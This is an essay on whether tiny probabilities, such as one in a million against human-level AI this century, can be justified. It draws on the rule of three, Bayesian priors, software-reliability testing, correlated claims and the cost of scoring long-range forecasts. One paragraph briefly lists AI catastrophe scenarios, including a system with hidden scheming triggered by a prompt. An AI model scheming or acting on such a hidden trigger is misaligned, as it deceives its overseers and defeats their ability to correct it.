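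Going from even odds to one in a million takes 20 bits of evidence, slightly less than learning a stranger's name provides, so the commenter isn't asking for an absurd amount. But it is hard to find an observation that would be a million times likelier in a century without human-level AI than in a century with it. A disappointing decade of research isn't strong enough evidence, since many technologies that eventually worked went through one.

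### Five thousand theorems

Counting can sometimes support a tiny probability even for a yes-or-no question. Alexander asks whether he can give a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will prove Pythagoras' theorem wrong next year. He can't just cite the proofs, because they might all contain a mistake. So he supposes that 5,000 great theorems have had about as much scrutiny, that people have known each for 200 years on average, and that nobody has ever disproved one. That makes a million theorem-years without a disproof, and he infers a rate below one per million.

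The numbers are only suppositions, and the inference has other weaknesses. A theorem counts as great partly because it has survived, so a result that mathematicians accepted for 50 years before finding a flaw would have dropped off the list. The 5,000 theorems also have to be comparable with Pythagoras's and able to fail independently, which they couldn't if they all relied on the same faulty principle. And a million cases without an error don't quite establish an error rate below one in a million. Most of these problems hardly matter for Pythagoras's theorem, which is much older and better checked than the average, but they would matter a great deal for a new argument about AI.

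The theorem count is also a record, even though the forecaster didn't have to compile it. It meets the requirement of a million comparable cases by using mathematicians' results.

Alexander tries two quicker ways to reach a small probability of error. If Pythagoras' theorem has 300 proofs and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are wrong is 10^-300. If a million mathematicians have read a proof and each had a 10% chance of missing an error, the chance that they all missed it is 10^-1,000,000. Both calculations treat the failures as independent. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that when they aren't, even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. Past some point, further agreement can lower confidence, because it starts to suggest that something has gone wrong. The paper also reports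 that in cryptography, where programs test whether huge numbers are prime, some analyses had understated an error rate by a factor of up to 2^80, or about 10^24.

### Coins, graphs and industrial revolutions

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay from the newsletter *From the New World*, defends assigning very low probabilities to AI catastrophe. It criticizes people who distrust every individual story about how AI could destroy humanity but still put the total risk at a few percent. The author thinks they rely on a bad intuition that once an extreme event has happened, an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger must have at least a 1% or 5% chance.

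The essay argues that this may be true of small systems, but that in large ones probabilities often go to nearly 0 or nearly 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it's below one in a trillion. Its less trivial example is a random graph, a set of points with links placed at random between them. In a large random graph, a path that visits every point exactly once almost certainly doesn't exist when links are scarce, but almost certainly does once the number of links passes a narrow range.

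The author says that none of this proves anything about real events and turns to economic history for evidence about them. Scientific and industrial revolutions began with a burst of innovation, spread into industry and then slowed down. According to the author, revolutions whose impact far exceeded AI's to date all reached diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence, because exponential growth eventually needs exponential resources.

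Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had objected that however large a system is, a person's reasoning about it is a small system that can go wrong. He described himself as a firm atheist who would not put the probability that God exists as low as 10^-20. The author calls this objection metaphysical and answers that historical patterns and models come with evidence, and that a critic should have to produce contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. The author thinks Nanda's argument suits Pascal's wager better than machine learning, and suspects the people who use it of being theologically motivated. The author also blames blogging, which rewards stories that people can reply to and so discourages anyone from just saying no.

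The last two points are about why people worry, and someone can worry for a silly reason and still be right. The demand for a definite flaw is stronger, and close to komponisto's view that doubt needs reasons. But the mathematical examples support less than the essay claims. The coin figure holds only if the coins are fair. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody has supplied double-headed ones, the chance of 20 heads is about one in 1,000 too. The graph result makes the probability extreme only for someone who knows which side of the threshold they are on. Someone who sees a 5% chance of being on the far side should give the outcome about a 5% chance. There have been only a handful of the revolutions, too few to get anywhere near one in a million by counting.

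One reader of the essay agreed that very low probabilities can be reasonable, but their own estimate was low rather than tiny. They gave a small chance to each of several scenarios, such as a powerful agent trained toward the wrong goal, a deliberately destructive system, or hidden scheming triggered by some prompt, and added up the chances. They then wondered whether they had good arguments for each one or just didn't like writing zero.

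### Is "no human-level AI" a lottery ticket?

Some claims about human-level AI are very improbable even to a person who is certain that it's coming. There are about 31,000 days between 2015 and 2100. If the first such system is equally likely to start up on any of those days and in any of 40 cities, a guess that names one day and one city has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

The claim that human-level AI will arrive this century doesn't specify a day, a city or a method. It covers every combination of these, so the large number of combinations gives no reason to think their total probability is small.

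The commenter could say that the real range of possibilities is much larger, because it includes everything engineers might build, and almost none of that would be intelligent. Alexander argues this way about Hell, which would need mechanisms for judging people, moving their souls and punishing them. Randomly arranged atoms would almost never produce it. They wouldn't produce a mind or a Boeing 747 either, but Boeing has built more than 1,500 747s because its engineers worked from a design. AI researchers are also working deliberately toward a goal, and the whole disagreement is about how well they can do that.

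That makes the commenter's claim look much more like a disputed yes-or-no question than a lottery ticket. Its probability could still be far from 50%, as it is for many yes-or-no questions, but evidence about AI research would have to justify that.

A detailed catastrophe scenario can be very unlikely even if every step sounds plausible. If it needs ten things to happen, and each has a 25% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of slightly less than one in a million. A skeptic can fairly give that probability to one particular story about a rogue AI.

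The broad class of bad outcomes includes all such stories, even the ones nobody has thought of. Ten thousand separate stories with a one-in-a-million chance each would add up to 1%. The people the essay criticizes can doubt every story and still worry about the total without contradicting themselves, just as someone can expect each lottery ticket to lose and still expect a winner. The skeptic has a good reply, which is that a lottery has a winner because the organizers guarantee one, and nobody has guaranteed that any of the stories about AI will come true.

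A 1940 article in *Scientific American* dismissed fears about nuclear chain reactions, including the fear that uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. The blog post *Don't Worry* compares the article with current talk about AI safety. The samples never exploded, but five years later a uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima. A reader in 1940 could have been right about the Columbia samples and still badly wrong to dismiss uranium explosions in general.

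### Choosing the comparison

If the probability has to come from evidence about AI, someone has to decide which past cases count. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance of a first success after a run of failures. After *n* years without a success, the rule gives a chance of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that at least one will occur in the next *m* years.

A skeptic in 2015 could have counted all of the roughly 300,000 years of human existence as years without human-level AI. The chance of it arriving in the following 85 years would then be 85 / 300,086, or about one in 3,500. A believer could have counted only the 59 years since researchers founded the field in 1956, which gives 85 / 145, or 59%. With the same formula, the choice of starting date changes the answer about 2,000-fold.

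A skeptic can object that 59% is surely too high, because the rule gives any new field a 50% chance of success in its first year. Believers can reply that nearly all of the 300,000 years shouldn't count, because nobody was trying to build AI in the Stone Age. But even if all those years count, the probability is still far above one in a million. To bring it that low, the record would need about 85 million years without a success.

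Other comparisons change the estimate again. The essay compares AI with earlier industrial revolutions, none of which led to superintelligence. One reader asked why *Homo sapiens*, who were smarter than the other hominids and (as the reader put it) exterminated them, didn't count as evidence. That comparison makes disaster look quite likely, but it is a single case, and the other hominids didn't design us the way people design AI.

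People on LessWrong call arguments over which past cases to compare a prediction with "reference class tennis". *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the view that such disputes are inevitable. Someone who compares a future war with all past wars may miss what is special about it, but limiting the comparison to wars between nuclear powers leaves almost no cases to count.

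The post is mostly about personal ambition. It argues that AI is making old base rates useless for anyone planning a research project or a startup, because those rates come from people who had to work without it. A mathematics researcher replied that AI tools had sped up their own output by a factor of 1.25 at best. If the post is right and its argument extends to forecasts of AI, the history of industrial revolutions is weaker evidence of where AI will stop, and the disappointments of earlier AI research are weaker evidence of whether it will succeed. That helps the believer against a skeptic who relies on history, but it doesn't give the believer a probability, and the skeptic would need some other support for a figure of one in a million.

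The skeptic might justify a small probability by pointing to a mechanism. People tried for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, but nobody needs to count their failures, because the laws of thermodynamics rule the machines out. If a comparable law ruled out human-level AI, it would justify the commenter's one in a million, or an even smaller probability. The believer's reply is that human brains are made of ordinary matter and already do what such a law would have to forbid. The skeptic can accept that and say that a machine may be possible but still take 500 years to build, but that is a claim about the speed of research, which the laws of thermodynamics can't support.

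## How many correct claims would support a given error rate

A skeptic who can't name a law of nature that rules out human-level AI can still point to a record of correct claims. Supporting a lower error rate requires a longer record, and the record must be longer still if it contains mistakes or if its claims could fail together. The arithmetic is simplest when the claims are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another.

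A forecaster with an error rate of one in a million would make one error on average across the million claims in Alexander's 27 volumes. If the claims are independent, the chance of no errors is 0.999999^1,000,000, or 0.37. The chance of exactly one error is also 0.37, so the forecaster would make at most one error about 74% of the time.

It's easy to replace an average of one error with a stricter limit without noticing. In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky allows about one error in a million statements, but for a trillion statements he asks whether the speaker could "not be wrong even once". Someone with an error rate of exactly one in a trillion would have a 63% chance of making at least one error in a trillion statements, so Yudkowsky made the requirement much stricter without saying so.

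A million correct claims in a row would not prove an error rate of one in a million. A forecaster who errs on average twice per million claims still has a 14% chance of getting a million in a row right, and one who errs three times per million has a 5% chance.

### The rule of three

Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the highest error rate that a record doesn't rule out at that level. For a record with no errors, it is the rate at which a forecaster would have only a 5% chance of doing so well. If *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of independent claims, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the bound is the value of *p* that solves

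(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which doctors use to put an upper limit on the risk of complications they haven't seen yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They worried that a surgeon who had never had a particular serious complication might conclude that the operation was safe. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley, who co-wrote *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983).

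A clean record of 30 claims bounds the error rate near 10%, 300 claims bound it near 1%, and 3,000 near 0.1%. If the record contains one error, the forecaster has to add the chance of exactly one error to the left-hand side of the equation, and similarly for two. That gives these lengths:

| Error rate to support | Claims needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
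| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% (the 2015 calculator's floor) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The last three rows are rounded. Three million claims would fill about 80 of Alexander's *War and Peace*-sized volumes, not 27. With two errors, the forecaster would need 168 volumes.

The forecaster also has to choose the number of claims in advance. Suppose someone plans for 3.0 million claims, makes one error, and continues to 4.7 million to try to qualify under the next column. For a forecaster whose error rate was exactly one in a million, this second try would raise the chance of qualifying from 5% to about 8%.

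The 95% means that, whatever their true error rates are, at most 5% of forecasters who calculate the bound this way will get a number below their own true rate. A particular forecaster's chance of being under the bound may not be 95%, since it also depends on how good they seemed before the record began. The 95% level is a convention. At 50% confidence, a clean record of 693,000 claims would support an error rate of one in a million, and at 99% it would take 4.6 million.

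*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule is pessimistic, and more so when people combine several bounds. Suppose a process can fail in ten separate ways, and each has a clean record of 3,000 independent cases. The rule gives a bound of 0.1% for each, and adding the ten bounds gives 1%. But if all ten rates really were 0.1%, the chance of ten clean records would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. Together, the ten records support a bound of about 0.1% on the total failure rate. This is a good reason to pool records before applying the rule, but a short record still can't support a low error rate.

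### What people believed beforehand

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian calculation uses an earlier opinion of the forecaster. This opinion, called the prior, spreads belief over the possible error rates before any claims resolve. The calculation then shifts belief towards the rates that fit the record.

The uniform prior treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* correct claims and no errors, the belief in each rate *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the next claim fails is the average of *p* under those beliefs, which comes to

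1 / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next claim will be wrong. After 1,000 correct claims and no errors, that chance is one in 1,002. Reducing it to one in a million takes 999,998 correct claims, about a third as many as the rule of three requires, because this Bayesian estimate averages over the possible error rates, while the rule of three gives an upper bound.

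The uniform prior, though it sounds neutral, assumes a 50% chance that the forecaster is wrong more often than right and only a one-in-a-million chance that the error rate is one in a million or lower. Statisticians have proposed other neutral priors, such as the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on error rates near 0 and 1. It gives a 1 / (2*n* + 2) chance that the next claim is wrong, about half the chance under the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never happened. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends building whatever people actually know into the prior.

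That advice is sensible when people know a lot. When they don't, an informative prior can produce a very low estimated error rate from very little evidence. Suppose somebody is sure that a forecaster errs either once in a million claims or once in 100, and thinks the two equally likely. A forecaster who errs once in 100 has about a one-in-23,000 chance of getting 1,000 claims right in a row. After such a run, this person would put the chance that the next claim is wrong at 1.4 in a million.

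The 1,000 correct claims supported such a low error rate because the prior excluded every rate in between. Suppose the prior instead gives a 10% chance that the forecaster errs once in 10,000 claims, and splits the other 90% equally between the original two rates. A forecaster who errs once in 10,000 claims gets 1,000 right about 90% of the time, so the run is hardly any evidence against that rate. With the same record, the chance that the next claim fails is now about 18 in a million, more than ten times higher than before.

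So a Bayesian can estimate an error rate of one in a million after a short record, but most of the confidence has to come from the prior, and readers can reasonably ask where the prior came from.

### One error in a thousand

Refuting a one-in-a-million error rate takes far fewer claims than supporting one. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 claims, gives each a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and gets one wrong. If the stated chances were right, the probability of making any errors was only about one in a thousand. The probability of making two or more was about one in two million.

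A forecaster who errs once in a million claims is only 2.7 times as likely to get 1,000 right in a row as one who errs once in a thousand. But the worse forecaster is more than 600 times as likely to make at least one error in those 1,000 claims. After one error in 1,000 claims, the lowest error rate consistent with the record, again at the 95% level, is about one in 19,500, which is about 50 times the stated rate of one in a million.

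The refutation takes little evidence, but it can go wrong. If a critic searches the records of a thousand forecasters who each made 1,000 such claims, the critic should expect to find about one error in total even if every forecaster was perfectly calibrated, so singling out the forecaster who made it doesn't show that this forecaster was poorly calibrated. Somebody also has to mark every claim as true or false, which is a lot of work, and markers make mistakes. If they wrongly mark one true claim in a thousand as false, a flawless forecaster will appear to make about one error per thousand claims.

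The forecaster can also say that the failed claim was never comparable with the others and take it off the list. Sometimes that will be true. But a forecaster who drops claims only after they fail can keep a perfect record, so the decision about which claims are comparable has to come before the results.

### Software that must almost never fail

The same arithmetic applied when engineers began using computers to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what it would take to test such software. The software was usually required to have a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for a flight of one to ten hours.

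A program with a 10^-9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10^10 hours. Engineers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but the cost of these systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. By the rule of three, supporting that failure rate at the 95% level would take about three times the average wait, with no failures in that time.

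Extrapolating from past improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Programmers can fix each bug they find, measure how often the program then fails, and fit a trend after several rounds. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But bugs became rarer as the program improved, so finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A forecaster who learns from their mistakes has a similar problem, because as their errors become rarer, their error rate takes longer to measure.

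Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. Starting from a prior that treats all failure rates alike, they found that a program that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An engineer would have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving the program even odds of running for a billion more.

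They then looked at an engineer with a stronger prior, who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the engineer has to begin with a 46% chance that the program will last the million hours, and a thousand hours without a failure raise it to 50%. In another, the engineer has to begin at 49.9%. The test barely changes what the engineer believes.

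One possible source for the prior is the method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini considered a software development method that had succeeded on every project so far. Under a uniform prior, ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-12 chance that the next project fails. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes the next project resembles the previous ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Forecasters have the same problem when they trust a method because it has worked before and apply it to a technology unlike any they have forecast.

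Over the next two decades, computers became fast enough to simulate very long tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their basic message still held. The doubt was now whether the simulated tests were realistic and whether the program that checked the answers could be trusted. Similarly, if forecasters filled out a record with a million quick, easily settled claims, they would have enough of them, but the question would then be whether quick claims are any guide to claims about the next century.

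Littlewood and Strigini also complained that readers had attributed fixed limits to them, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Likewise, the arithmetic limits how much a record of a given length can contribute to the case for a low probability, but it doesn't set a minimum probability that a person may state.

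A newer approach, conservative Bayesian inference, is meant to keep conclusions from depending on parts of the prior that nobody can justify. Salako and Zhao trace it to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. An engineer rarely has grounds for a complete prior, but may be able to defend part of one, such as a 75% chance that a program fails less than once in 100,000 uses. The method considers every prior that fits the defended part and uses the one that, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), gives the least confidence.

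This caution greatly increases the number of correct results needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) took a fairly modest claim, that a program has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, supporting the claim takes 4,602 tasks in a row without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the worst prior that matches those three probabilities, supporting the same claim takes 46,861 tasks without failure. If one task fails, the totals rise to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst one.

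Both calculations assign the same amount of belief to each range, so the tenfold difference comes from how the uniform prior spreads belief within the ranges. Very few people could justify that particular spread. Salako and Muhammad found that, for some other partial beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure can support the claim.

### Claims that fail together

If long records are impossible, engineers can try to combine short ones. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all three versions and goes with the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show how much this result depends on independence. For a program that runs once a second for an hour, assuming independence gives a failure probability of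 about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran a million inputs through 27 versions of a program. On average, each version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same inputs.

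An experiment like this can expose dependence between bad programs, but it can't establish that very good ones are independent. Butler and Finelli write of such experiments that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". They imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who ran them for 100 years would most likely never see them fail together. If the engineers concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate the system's failure rate at about three in 10 billion per hour, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

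Claims about the future can share difficulties in the same way. A rough way to allow for this is to calculate the effective number of claims, the number of independent claims that would carry as much information as the related ones. Write 1 for a claim that fails and 0 for a claim that holds, and let *v* be the variance of each such number. The average of *n* independent claims has a variance of *v*/*n*. If every pair of claims has a correlation of *r*, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together, the variance of the average grows to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An independent set with the same variance would contain

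*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

claims. A thousand claims with a correlation of 0.1 therefore count as about 10. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Correlation between claims | Effective number of 1,000 claims | Effective number of a million claims | Most that any number of claims can count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
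| 0.001 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 909 | 9,901 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 500,000 | 1 million |

Supporting a one-in-a-million error rate takes 3.0 million independent claims. To reach that number, the correlation between forecasts would have to be below about one in three million, which is too small for anyone to measure.

The way questions are written can create correlation. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored answers to questions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, so one country's decision could settle several questions at once.

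However, the formula describes only the variance of an average. Two sets of claims can have the same average error rate and the same correlation but very different chances of containing no errors. When errors are rare, the effective number of claims is therefore only a guide, and it's safer to ask what would make the claims fail.

### One false assumption behind a million claims

Suppose a forecaster makes a million claims about the coming century, and 100,000 of them depend on the same assumption. The assumption has a 1% chance of being false. If it's false, all 100,000 claims fail, and otherwise every claim holds.

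The expected number of errors is 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000. That is an expected error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than one in a million. But there is a 99% chance that the assumption is true, in which case the forecaster makes a million correct claims and no errors. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of three in a million, which is more than 300 times too low because the claims aren't independent, as the rule requires.

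Some claims in Alexander's imaginary volumes could fail together like this. If he is wrong that there will be no superintelligent AI, that AI might well find the geoengineering fix that another of his claims rules out, and it might also prove that P = NP, if that is true. The same goes for any claim in the 27 volumes that holds only because the problem is too hard for human researchers.

The forecaster whose million claims all proved correct knows that the assumption behind them held this time, but has learned very little about how often assumptions of that kind hold, because a million claims in one history test the assumption only once. If the assumption had a 10% chance of being false, the record would still be perfect nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, bounding the chance of a false assumption at 1% takes about 300 separate histories, each with its own comparable assumption,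 and a forecaster looking back on one century has only one.

The average error rate is also misleading about individual claims. In the example, 900,000 claims have no chance of failing, and each of the other 100,000 has a 1% chance. Anyone relying on one of those 100,000 should use 1%, not the 0.1% average. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend that software engineers estimate the chance that a key assumption is false and, if they can't tell what would happen in that case, assume that the system would fail.

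The effective number happens to work well in this example. If nobody knows which claims are exposed, the correlation between two claims is about 0.1, so the million claims count as about 10, and 10 independent claims with an error rate of one in a thousand have a 99% chance of all being correct. But the effective number stops working if the example changes slightly, so that each claim has a one-in-2,000 chance of failing independently and a shared assumption has a 0.25% chance of being false, which would make a fifth of the claims false. The average error rate, the correlation and the effective number are still about one in a thousand, 0.1 and 10. However, the forecaster should now expect about 500 independent errors even if the assumption is true, so a clean record is practically impossible.

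A million correct claims in a row is therefore very good evidence against frequent, separate mistakes. If the forecaster were careless with facts or bad at arithmetic, errors would have shown up long before the end. But the record is poor evidence about a single failure that could make every claim wrong at once.

More clean results can even lower confidence in a low error rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an engineer who is 75% sure, before testing, that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. The engineer wants to be confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000, but allows some chance that the test results are correlated. At first, each clean test raises the engineer's confidence, but eventually further clean tests lower it. Even a program that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail at some point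 in a million independent tests, so a long enough clean run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures.

If the program might be perfect, confidence levels off instead of falling. For example, with a 70% chance of a faultless program and a 10% chance of correlated tests, it can't rise above about 87.5% in the worst case, because no number of clean tests can distinguish a program that never fails from tests that never catch it failing. Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures could remove this limit. In their example of self-driving cars, confidence could eventually approach 100% only after some failures, because these showed that the cars didn't just repeat what they had done on the previous mile. For the same reason, a forecaster with a few scattered errors in a very long record may deserve more trust than one with no known errors.

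## Whether long-range forecasts can be scored in large numbers

Supporting an error rate of one in a million takes about three million long-range forecasts with no errors. Someone has to find or write these forecasts, wait for the dates they refer to, and mark each one true or false. Old forecasts look like the quickest source, because people have published predictions about the coming decades since at least the 1960s.

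*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reviews the few studies that had checked large collections of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker whose staff make long-range forecasts about their own grants. He considered scoring some old forecasting exercises himself but decided that the results wouldn't be worth the effort, and he commissioned a follow-up to the study with the clearest methods. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of this work. The records are too poor to show how often long-range forecasts are right.

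### Forecasts that nobody can mark

A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. The level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, though not by much. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Muehlhauser asks what accuracy score counts as reliable, and the forecast doesn't give one.

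Another 1964 forecast was for a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A third forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, so the forecast came true if playing chess well is enough to qualify.

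Long-range forecasts are especially hard to score because they often describe things that nobody has defined yet. One remedy is to name judges who will decide whether the forecast came true. The forecasting website Metaculus once asked whether two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would vote if they disagreed. With this method, forecasters have to predict how the judges will rule as well as what the physics will show, and allow for the chance that a judge can't or won't answer. Judges named today will also almost certainly be dead by the end of a hundred-year forecast.

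A precise forecast can still be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual number, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Government agencies also stop collecting some statistics, and a forecaster can't know which ones will still exist in 30 years.

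Most of the old forecasts also lack probabilities. A forecaster whose claims come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each claim 50%, but very overconfident if they gave each 90%. Words like "possibly" and "likely" don't help much, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence. The problem is worse for very small probabilities, because testing a one-in-a-million error rate requires knowing which claims the forecaster held with that much confidence, and the old documents rarely include that information.

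### Easy claims and convenient questions

A forecaster can be right very often by making easy claims, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world's population will be above 5 billion in ten years. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 hard claims about technology and gets ten of them wrong. Adding 999,900 correct claims like the one about population cuts the error rate from 10% to one in 100,000, though the forecaster knows no more about technology. Similarly, a forecaster can achieve impressive calibration by giving a 50% chance of heads on many fair coin flips.

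Comparing the forecaster with a baseline exposes this kind of padding. If a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data gets the same claims right, the forecaster has shown no special skill. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts' forecasts for two decades, used random guessing as his baseline, which was possible because each question had a fixed list of answers. If a country's borders can expand, contract or stay the same, a random guess is right a third of the time. Muehlhauser found that long-range exercises rarely allow such a comparison, and he wasn't convinced by the attempts he found.

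Scores can also be adjusted for difficulty. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each person is. Muehlhauser mentions a 2017 proposal to apply it to forecasters, though he hadn't evaluated it. The method would be least useful for near-certain claims, because when everybody gets almost every question right, the answers contain very little information about which questions were hard.

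Fixing the questions before anyone knows the answers also prevents the record from containing too few questions about surprising events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down unexpectedly. Before the shutdown, people could reasonably have asked many questions about the company's results for the following year. Someone who writes the questions afterwards, from news reports, will ask fewer of them because reporters have stopped writing about the company.

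The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. "There will be no human-level AI by 2100" fails this requirement today because it could be proven false in any year before 2100 but can't be confirmed until then. If a critic collected a million claims of this kind and scored only those that had already resolved, every scored claim would be wrong.

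The remaining obstacles Muehlhauser describes would limit what a forecasting record could show even if someone scored it. Many exercises had no plan to check the forecasts, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent ones ever checked them, so the forecasters may not have been trying very hard. Very few studies assigned methods to forecasters at random, so very few could show which methods made forecasts more accurate.

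It's also unclear how well a good result on one set of questions would generalize to others. Tetlock chose his questions carefully, and past frequencies were available for them. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly, sometimes about events that had never happened. Human-level AI has never happened either, so a forecaster could do very well on Tetlock's questions without having shown any skill at predicting it.

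### The labour and the wait

If all three million claims were perfectly clear and a marker needed five minutes for each, scoring them would take 250,000 hours, or 125 working years of 2,000 hours.

Five minutes per claim is probably too little. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert forecaster to find the answers to 100 questions about events of the previous few months. Each question took 13 minutes on average, even with AI help. Scoring an old technology forecast may also take several experts' opinions. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 637 expert assessments of 81 statements, nearly eight each, and the experts sometimes disagreed. At that ratio, three million claims would need about 24 million assessments.

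| How people mark three million claims | Assessments | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment per claim, five minutes each | 3 million | 250,000 | 125 |
| One assessment per claim, 13 minutes each | 3 million | 650,000 | 325 |
| Kott and Perconti's ratio, five minutes each | 24 million | 2.0 million | 980 |
| Kott and Perconti's ratio, 13 minutes each | 24 million | 5.1 million | 2,600 |

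At $50 an hour, this would cost between $12.5 million and about $250 million. A government or a large foundation could afford that, but three million hundred-year claims made in 2026 would still not resolve until 2126. Tetlock asked his experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, the last of which were due by 2026. When he published his book on the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

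### Machines that write and mark questions

In 2025 and 2026 researchers automated much of this work with language models. Some earlier tests of AI forecasters generated questions automatically from regularly published data such as economic indicators and sports statistics. Bosse and colleagues, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, complain that this produces questions that are trivial or closely related to one another. They say that existing tests, including the regularly updated benchmark ForecastBench, depend either on that method or on a lot of human work.

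Their own system starts from news articles and company forecasts. One AI agent searches the web and proposes questions, another adds exact criteria, and others remove questions that are ambiguous, too easy, or hard to settle. From 2,500 texts, the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. It wrote them around the start of October 2025 about events between 15 October and 31 December, so the horizons ranged from about two weeks to three months. In January 2026, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and one built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled their disagreements.

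In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues produced many more questions, mainly to train a forecasting model. They had a language model draft about 745,000 questions from 248,321 news articles, each with a short answer, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. A second model discarded most of them, often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Over 40% of the questions it selected revealed the answer in their own text, so it rewrote or dropped those. The final set had 52,183 questions. At that yield, three million questions would require about 14 million articles.

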